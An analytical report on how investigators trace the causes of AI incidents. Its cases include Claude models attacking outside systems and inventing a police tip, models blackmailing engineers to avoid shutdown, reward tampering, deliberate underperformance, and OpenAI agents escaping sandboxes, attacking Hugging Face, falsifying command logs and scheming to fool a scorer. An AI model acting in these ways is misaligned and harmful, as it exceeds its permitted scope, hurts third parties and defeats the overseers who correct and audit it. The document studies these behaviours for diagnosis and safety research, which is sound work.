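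Anthropic found no such rise. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it. The rates for four other models stayed level or fell. Rewards therefore don't seem to have encouraged the habit overall. But most of these cases were mild, such as a model reasoning that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed an instruction. A severe form could still have become more common in a small group of tasks while the overall rate fell.

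One group of tasks did look suspicious. Flaws in some exercises on using websites had made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes invented data or bypassed warnings, then justified this by noting that the site was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The sites were in fact simulated, but the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, and to treat harm in a simulation as acceptable.

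That would explain the incident well, but other figures make it less convincing. Late in training, such justifications appeared more often in the newer Opus 5 (about 0.21% of the relevant episodes) than in Mythos 5 (about 0.14%). Yet Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of the simulated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

Biased reasoning may not explain why Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 either. In simulated tests that scored bias from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 4.6 and several other older models scored worse. But Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the exercises. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or better at finding a way to finish the task.

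Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its best evidence concerns training that the released Mythos 5 didn't receive. The company had built some early exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The two versions performed about equally well on its safety tests at the time, and Anthropic released the one trained without the exercises because employees found it much more usable.

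Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it started from a copy of the weights saved midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. This copy had an average bias score of about 5.2. Further training with more of these exercises reduced the score to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same copy, scored 4.1.

Because both versions started from the same weights, any real difference between them must come almost entirely from later training. The experiment shows what would have reduced the bias, but it doesn't establish the cause. The released version's training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have made it less likely to check whether a target was allowed. Anthropic does not report testing that penalty separately.

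### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic also suspects that flawed training environments taught its models to pursue high scores too single-mindedly. A model "reward hacks" when it earns a high score without doing the assigned task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. In spring 2026, during a month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

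To see how much damage such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that models could exploit. In simulations, this version broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The model from before this training and several released models behaved less badly.

Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. The deliberately mistrained model attacked the simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

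This is good evidence that exploitable environments can cause such behavior, because Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training. It's much weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which trained on a mixture of sound and flawed environments. Mythos 5 was also one of the eight models that never attacked in the OpenAI simulation. If reward hacking were the main reason for its behavior, one might expect it to have attacked at least occasionally. Anthropic could learn more by training models on mixtures with different shares of exploitable environments and finding the share at which harmful actions begin.

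### Checks by METR and the British government

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews a different Anthropic document and relies only on the company's written report from August. The review is therefore not an independent test of Anthropic's diagnosis.

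A separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better outside evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

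AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain what happened there. Mythos 5 overstepped with two different groups of testers, which suggests that the model itself was part of the problem. But both tests asked it to hack something, and both ran without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. The dispute matters because Anthropic's diagnosis of a training cause rests partly on that improvement.

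Awareness of a test could make a model behave better or worse. A model may behave better if it suspects someone is judging its conduct, but the Claude models in Anthropic's simulations did severe harm only when they described the situation as at least partly fake. An experiment would need to vary these two beliefs separately, for example by telling a model that its targets are simulated but that examiners will assess whether it respects limits.

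### The false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company, quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. On July 18, the model used the form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

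Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions banned several kinds of action, including purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

The missing ban is a specification gap, and including the ban might well have prevented the tip. But its absence can't fully explain why the model invented a witness's memory. A model more strongly disposed toward honesty could have filled in a harmless form elsewhere instead of this one. The task probably contributed too, since asking a model to make up an example and then act it out on a live page makes it easy to confuse a demonstration with a real report.

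Anthropic could separate these causes by rerunning the task on copies of such pages, once with a ban on form submissions and once with only a reminder that a real person may read what the model sends. If the reminder alone stopped the false tips, the main problem would be that the model had lost track of the consequences, as in the security tests.

Other models in the October report exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

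### Blackmail in a fictional company

In an earlier case, Anthropic came to place less blame on its post-training rewards. In 2025, it published simulated tests in which AI models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

One early suspicion was that post-training had accidentally rewarded this behavior. The main alternative was that it came from pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it. Kutasov and colleagues now think the second explanation is mostly right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas the model in the blackmail tests could use tools and act on its own.

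To investigate, they ran a smaller version of the safety training on a smaller model. The rate of harmful behavior fell slightly, then leveled off early. If this training had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the experiment focused on safety data, so it provides weaker evidence about the rest of post-training, such as coding exercises.

A second test changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then reads the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues found that a habit can stay largely confined to the persona under which a model learned it, and this may also be true of Claude's good behavior. But harmful behavior was still fairly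 common under the name Claude, so the name can explain only part of it.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from changing the training. In one experiment, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests reduced harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%. Conversations in which Claude advises users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

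The researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories targeted the blackmail tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, models that started out better behaved remained so throughout later reinforcement learning, which also makes it less likely that the rewards caused the harmful behavior.

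Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the safety training had a gap. They are weaker evidence about which pretraining text was responsible, which Anthropic believes was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as an instruction not to flatter reduces flattery whatever its cause.

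Pretraining text also contains many stories about people who use a secret to save themselves, and a model could have learned blackmail from those. Anthropic could test this by giving the base model the same scenario with a human employee facing dismissal instead of an AI facing shutdown. If the employee resorted to blackmail as often as the AI, we wouldn't need stories about evil AIs to explain the result. A more direct test would be to pretrain two small models, one with stories about evil AIs and one without, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report doing this.

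Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in these tests. The company had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score and Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate are weak evidence that it fixed the underlying problem. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

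Later models can also override people in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in five, though both always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behavior, so these figures don't show how often it would happen in real use.

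## What evidence tells one cause from another

When Anthropic diagnosed Claude's attacks on real organizations, it had the transcripts, the weights and the training runs, and it still found no single root cause. Most investigators have far less to work with and must rely on cruder signs. The table compares the incidents by six of these signs. A dash means that nobody tested for the sign or that nobody published a clear result.

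| Incident | Onset | Where it appeared | After a prompt change | Across model versions | Written rule | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Days, with a new model | ChatGPT | Weaker | Milder in March version | Forbade it | Weaker, not gone |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Months | ChatGPT, Codex, Arena | Also rose without Nerdy prompt | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | None | – |
| Grok on South Africa | Sudden | @grok | Apparently stopped in hours | – | Unpublished | – |
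| Grok's Hitler posts | Overnight | @grok | Unclear, bot shut down | Name returned through search | Contradictory | Unclear, bot shut down |
| Meta's flirting chatbots | No clear start | Meta's apps | – | – | Allowed romance | – |
| Grok's undressed images | Surge in requests | Grok on X | – | Reported since summer 2025 | Allowed part of it | – |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025 | In steps | Several models and platforms | – | Several models | Not relevant | Faults fixed separately |
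| Claude Code, 2026 | In steps | Claude Code, not the API | Slightly better on one test | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Not relevant | Changes reversed separately |
| Bing's threats | Present at launch | Bing, rarely ChatGPT | – | Also in a 2022 test version | Partly covered it | – |
| Grok's praise of Musk | Days, with a new model | Apparently @grok only | – | – | Partly covered it | – |
| Claude's attacks in tests | No clear start | Security tests | Depended on wording and timing | Four models | Scope left unstated | – |

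The speed of onset is fairly weak evidence because a sudden start rules out little except slow drift, though it is what people notice first. Users can also cause a surge by copying each other, as they did with Grok's images.

The range of products affected is usually more informative than how suddenly the fault began. Suppose an investigator thinks a prompt edit and new weights are equally likely causes, and that 90% of faults from prompt edits and 60% of faults from weight changes start suddenly. A sudden start then makes the edit only 1.5 times as likely as new weights. If 80% of faults from prompt edits affect a single product, but only 10% of faults from weight changes do, seeing the fault in just one product raises the odds to 12 to 1 in favor of the edit. These numbers are invented, and combining them this way assumes that the two signs are independent. A company that runs a separate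 model for one product could change its weights overnight and produce both signs at once. A fault in many products also doesn't have to come from the weights, since Anthropic's 2025 server faults affected several models.

To test whether a line in a prompt is causing a behavior, deleting the line is much better than adding an instruction against the behavior, which is what OpenAI did for flattery and goblins. If the behavior survives the deletion, the line can't be the only thing sustaining it.

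If a habit persists across model versions, that suggests it is in the weights or the training data. But a company can also carry a prompt, a harness or a search tool from one model to the next. Claude Code gave two Opus models the same word limit, which lowered both models' scores, and Grok 4 found the name "MechaHitler" on the web.

A written rule is mainly useful for eliminating explanations. If it clearly forbade the behavior, a missing rule was not the cause. If it allowed the behavior, something else may still have made the model more likely to produce it. Meta's standards, for example, permitted flirtatious replies but didn't require them.

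A successful rollback shows that the cause was among the changes it reversed. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o reversed every training change in the update at once, so it couldn't show which one caused the problem.

### Asking why a model acted

These signs can help locate a change in a product, but they reveal little about why a model working on its own does something alarming. Researchers call the study of this question model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The model may have been confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, in which case a filter that asks a person to approve destructive actions should be enough. But if it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter.

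The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent. It lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and removing that instruction reduced the rate to 18%. In another, models working on math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

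The blackmail result is good evidence about the prompt because the researchers removed something. The shutdown result is weaker evidence because a clearer order could either resolve confusion or suppress a tendency to resist shutdown. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Why did my model do that?* complained that people object that "the model is confused" extremely often. In the researcher's own tests, OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose, and the results suggested that it did so partly to avoid consequences for its deployment.

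The research paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to come up with possible explanations. They then edit the prompt or the environment to test what each explanation predicts. The researchers practiced on six simulated settings. They had no independent record of the true motives, so they looked for separate experiments that supported the same explanation.

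One of their subjects, an open model called Kimi K2 Thinking, had to add an automatic type check to a software library, but the library already contained many errors that blocked its work. In 13% of runs, it broke its instructions by working around the errors instead of fixing them. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be. If avoiding that work was the motive, the model should cheat less when there are fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

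The researchers also tested whether Kimi tried to hide its cheating. They let it choose how broadly someone would review its work, and it did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating. They concluded that Kimi did tend to avoid effort, but they had no substantial evidence that it knew the user would object. The review test may have been confusing or too obviously a test, so its negative result isn't strong evidence that Kimi wasn't trying to hide its cheating.

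Aditya and Gerson compared a model's stated reasons with the measured causes in *Why did my model do that?*. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, then let it discover that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added warnings to the email in 65% of runs. It never did so when harmless material replaced the surveillance details. Removing only the ethical concerns, by changing the surveillance from people to vehicles, lowered the rate to 35%.

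When asked to justify its edits, the model cited investor protection every time, the law 97% of the time and ethics 84% of the time. But telling it that investors faced no risk reduced the warnings only to 54%, a much smaller effect than removing the ethical concerns. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, so its answers had some value, but they depended on how the question was asked.

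In another of their tests, DeepSeek R1 read a note describing how an earlier copy of itself had tampered with an evaluation. It concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note blamed a human whistleblower. In its reasoning, it often mentioned being the same model as the earlier copy. Regenerating such sentences until they disappeared reduced concealment to 33.0%. The two experiments gave different effect sizes but pointed to the same cause, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

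*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. The software searches ordinary transcripts for odd behavior, then tries 5 to 15 prompt edits and collects 30 responses to each. Thirty responses are enough to detect large effects, but a real rise from 50% to 60% would usually go unnoticed.

They also used the results to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. AI agents had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior, and agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The behaviors were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might help more with deception. Still, the result is another reason to trust Anthropic's edited transcripts more than its internal readings of Mythos 5.

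A single case can't show how far a cause extends, so in *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied 12 features of the environment across 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that a model deliberately pursuing its own aims would have reason to respond to them, and six were not. A model whose misbehavior depends mainly on strategic features is more concerning than one that responds to irrelevant wording.

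### Tracing a habit to its training data

Model forensics can reveal a disposition without revealing which part of training produced it. One way to search for the source is to use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. Researchers record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it shows a trait such as sycophancy and while it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

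v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

They then measure how much further along v a training example lies than the base model's usual activity. An example with a high score is likely to push the model toward the trait. The measure can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss. For instance, praise for Dana's pastry plan contains nothing offensive but might score highly on a sycophancy vector.

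In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri extended the idea. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The earlier version refused harmful requests even when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but the later version often complied with such requests.

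The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions' answers. They then searched about 378,000 training pairs for those whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Researchers retrained the model to test whether these pairs mattered. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but this is not a better estimate of how much of the problem the pairs caused, because swapping the labels also teaches the model to refuse. AI models had written the training answers, and removing those from the worst four of the 20 models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

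Once the researchers had built the vector, the search cost about $30. A method based on gradients, which measure how each training example would change the model's weights, cost $320, and an AI judge cost $500. OpenAI could try a similar search on GPT-4o, since it has the data and both versions of the model. But *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that sycophancy is spread across preference data, so filtering it out means removing much of the data.

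Nautiyal's own experiments concern reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it generates. Nautiyal planted a habit in a small model by rewarding some early answers that responded to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then checked whether gradient methods could find those answers.

The methods seemed to work at first, but ranking training steps only by the size of their adjustments, ignoring the habit, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. This simple ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. Results for individual answers were also unstable. One method scored 0.624 on one set of answers and 0.526 on a fresh set from the same model, where 0.5 is chance.

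Retraining gave a much clearer result. In a closely matched earlier setup, leaving the rewarded answers out of training reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random answers changed nothing. Attribution scores are therefore a good way to choose what to remove, but finding out whether the removed data mattered still requires retraining the model.

Other work tries to make tracing faster or more reliable. *Concept Influence* (2026), which FAR.AI summarizes on its *All Publications* page, is more than 20 times faster than standard methods but becomes less accurate when the data differ greatly from the data used to set it up. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing after the fact becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training. It proposes teaching the model to report where its knowledge came from. OpenAI has compared models before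 and after harmful fine-tuning, found the internal features that changed most, and amplified them to see which ones produced the behavior. This method does not identify which training examples caused the changes.

### Another way to sort causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the product. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the model receives. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The table matches this report's six causes to these groups and to the records that would help identify them.

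| Cause | Category in the framework | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | System if the system prompt is vague, contextual if the task is | Guidance and instructions in force |
| Training failure | System | Training data, feedback and change logs |
| Prompt edit | System | Dated system prompts |
| Contaminated context | Contextual | Web pages, files and tool results received |
| Serving or harness fault | System | Component logs and configuration |
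| User provocation | Contextual | All the user's messages |

Ezell and colleagues use both ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's remarks about South Africa as examples of system factors. That category is too broad for diagnosis, because fixing the flattery required a different model, while fixing Grok's remarks required changing a sentence in its prompt. But their framework also covers the error a model makes during a task, which the six causes leave out. Mythos 5 made such an error, in understanding or decision-making, when it dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. Training may have made it prone to such errors, so one incident can involve both a training failure and the cognitive error it led to.

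They acknowledge that the categories overlap and suggest choosing whichever one helps find a fix. They also want developers to keep complete logs, including the model's reasoning, its exact version and its settings. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so investigators who started two months after an incident might have found little left. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that companies rarely save the full text assembled for the model at each step, without which nobody can properly rerun the incident.

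### When two changes share the blame

Even perfect records may not reveal a single root cause. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a new model and edits its system prompt in the same week. It later measures the rate of bad replies for all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 5% |
| New model | 5% | 60% |

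Each change alone raises the rate of bad replies from 1% to 5%. Together, they would produce 9% if their effects added and 25% if their effects multiplied. The actual rate is 60%, so most of the bad replies come from the interaction between the two changes.

An engineer restores the old prompt, sees the rate fall from 60% to 5%, and blames the new prompt. A colleague restores the old model instead, sees the same fall, and blames the new model. The new prompt and the new model were both necessary for the 60% rate, so neither was sufficient on its own.

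The company might still want to say how much of the 59-point rise each change caused. The answer depends on the method.

| Method | Share due to model | Share due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone to the old setup | 7% | 7% |
| Remove each change alone from the new setup | 93% | 93% |
| Count in order, with the model changed first | 7% | 93% |
| Average over both orders | 50% | 50% |

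The first method leaves 86% of the rise unexplained, and the second assigns 186% of it. The last, known in game theory as the Shapley value, always adds up to 100%, but it does this by splitting the joint effect equally. The 50% therefore does not mean that half the bad replies came from the prompt. A company deciding what to reverse should look at the four measured rates.

In the investor email test, Aditya and Gerson found an interaction between the company's country and signs that the email was misleading. After they removed several other reasons for concern, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings from 18% to 13%. When they also removed those signs, the same move reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. If they had tested the country only with the signs present, it would have looked almost irrelevant.

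Ten possible changes would produce 1,024 combinations, and reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate takes roughly 280 replies in each group, so measuring every combination is a lot of work. Investigators can start with the changes that have the strongest evidence of causing the behavior, but they should test those together as well as separately.

### Specification gap, training failure or both

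Asking whether the written guidance or the training was at fault is useful when the answer determines what to repair, as with ChatGPT's flattery and Meta's chatbots. It is less useful for a server fault, which involves neither, or for Grok in February 2025, when the suspect sentence was both the prompt and the published rule.

Both answers can also be true, as in Anthropic's security tests, where the instructions did not state the scope and the models were too willing to continue.

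Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose a model with a vague rule and a badly weighted reward gives bad replies 35% of the time. Fixing only the rule lowers this to 30%, because the reward still favors bad replies. Fixing only the reward has the same effect, because the trainers still don't know which replies to discourage. Fixing both lowers it to 2%. A developer that tried each repair separately might conclude that neither the rule nor the reward mattered much.

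## How developers explain incidents and who can check them

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies whose models misbehaved. The explanation a company gives affects its reputation, legal liability and repair costs, so it has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The table compares the main explanations.

| What the developer blamed | Incident | Evidence it published | What the explanation leaves out | Later revision |
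|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed employee | Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | The line was already public | Why nobody had to approve the edit | None known |
| An unnamed person's edit | Grok on South Africa | None of the edited text | How the edit got past review | None known |
| Old code | Grok's Hitler posts | The suspect lines, without test results | Why the model went along with them | Musk also blamed the model |
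| Users | Bing's threats | The share of chats that were long | Hostile replies in short chats | None known |
| Users | Grok's undressed images | None | xAI's own lenient instructions | None known |
| Errors in a document | Meta's flirting chatbots | None | Who wrote the passages and why | None known |
| Tuning that lacked an exception | Gemini's images | None | Whether the written guidance had the exception | None known |
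| The test setup | Claude's attacks in tests | Accounts of the incidents | The models' own tendencies | Yes, within six weeks |
| Internet text | Claude's blackmail | Training experiments | Which text mattered | Replaced a suspicion about rewards |
| Training, and its own decision to launch | ChatGPT's flattery | A timeline and a list of changes | How much each change contributed | Expanded within days |

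When developers gave little or no evidence for an explanation, they mostly blamed people or documents. These explanations also take the least effort to act on. They can still be true, as xAI's was in February 2025.

Blaming an employee doesn't explain how the employee's change reached the public. By May 2025, xAI had known for three months that one person could change Grok's instructions without approval. The South Africa incident was therefore partly a failure of the company's controls, whoever made the edit.

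OpenAI admitted that launching the flattering model was a mistake. This admission is more believable than most explanations because it made the company look worse. But an admission can still be incomplete, as the New York Times's reporting on earlier staff warnings suggests.

If a company never changes its explanation of an incident, the explanation may have been right the first time, or the company may have stopped investigating. Anthropic revised its account of Claude's attacks after running new experiments, and it put more of the blame on its own models. Both facts make the second account more convincing than the first.

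### Chatbots as witnesses

Grok wrote its apology for the image of two young girls because a user asked for one. Another user asked for a defiant non-apology about the same controversy, and Grok wrote that too. Some news outlets used the apology in place of an official response, which xAI hadn't given.

A chatbot's statement is evidence only if the chatbot would probably have answered differently had the facts been different. Suppose Grok, when asked to apologize for a safeguard failure, does so 95% of the time if a safeguard has failed and 90% of the time if none has. An apology then raises the odds of a failure by only about 6%.

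A model is an especially unreliable source on its own training. Training changes its weights but doesn't give it a log of which answers scored highly. Anything it writes about its training must come from text it learned or text in the current conversation, and people wrote most of that text before the model existed. If asked why it kept mentioning goblins, GPT-5.5 could have done little more than guess, as people on Hacker News did.

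A model can report its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the text it receives. Users have extracted real prompts from Bing and ChatGPT by asking. But a model can't see earlier versions of its prompt, or the prompt of another product that uses the same weights. After a company has corrected the prompt, the model can no longer quote the old wording and may invent an instruction that fits news reports of the incident.

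One way to check whether a model has revealed its real prompt is to request it in many new conversations, with different wording and no mention of the suspected line. Nearly identical copies would suggest that the text is real, because invented text should vary. Tufekci's text from Grok could have been genuine, but a single copy isn't enough to tell.

Questions about motives are even harder, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded, as it did in the investor email test.

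### The misuse defense

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. According to TechSpot, they accused OpenAI of distributing "a defective product" that gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, and of failing to warn parents about known dangers.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the harm resulted, "in whole or in part", from Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, and that he had broken its terms. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

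The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Raine, for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI's argument is about liability and doesn't establish what caused the incident. The phrase "in whole or in part" would cover a user who contributed 1% of the cause as well as one who contributed all of it. A user can also break the terms of use and still receive a reply that the specification forbids. Safety rules about suicide exist mainly for people in danger, so a conversation with one of them is a foreseeable use.

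The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT's safety training often worked. But the lawsuit is about its other replies, and we can't tell from the number of referrals how many of those were bad. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which suggests that training was part of the problem.

The update that made ChatGPT so flattering can't have contributed to Raine's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died on April 11. Earlier versions of GPT-4o also flattered people, so sycophancy could still have played a part.

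A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no outside researcher could get. An expert with the full chats and the model versions Raine used could rerun the conversations with and without the messages that OpenAI considers misuse. If the model still gave harmful replies without those messages, misuse would be a weak explanation for the replies.

However, a court may decide a case without establishing why an AI system behaved as it did. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants the case dismissed, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If the court agrees, OpenAI could win without anyone explaining ChatGPT's replies.

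### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The most detailed outside check so far followed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done.

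*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through a shared software store that OpenAI had not meant them to use that way. About 700 of them joined the attack. In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs.

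Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags without fooling anything.

Early accounts said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

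An AI did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. OpenAI also describes the agents' worries about the scorer, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. But the difference matters when choosing a fix, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that already have the flags.

#### Access and its limits

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

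The investigators checked the larger collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The episode is a good argument for outside investigation because the investigators noticed a gap in the evidence and got the company to fill most of it.

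About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the attack. The investigators couldn't run that model, so they couldn't use resampling, which Anthropic had used with Mythos 5.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, but the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no case where their AI analysts lied, but couldn't rule it out.

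In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of the commands they ran. Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* that the agents did not alter their written reasoning, so she and her colleagues could read their plans for the fakes. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, and they might have missed more skillful ones.

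#### What the investigators could ask and publish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI added the last question and limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the agents' earlier message boards and their later takeover of one of OpenAI's computer clusters.

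The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents did, but had to leave OpenAI to determine the root cause.

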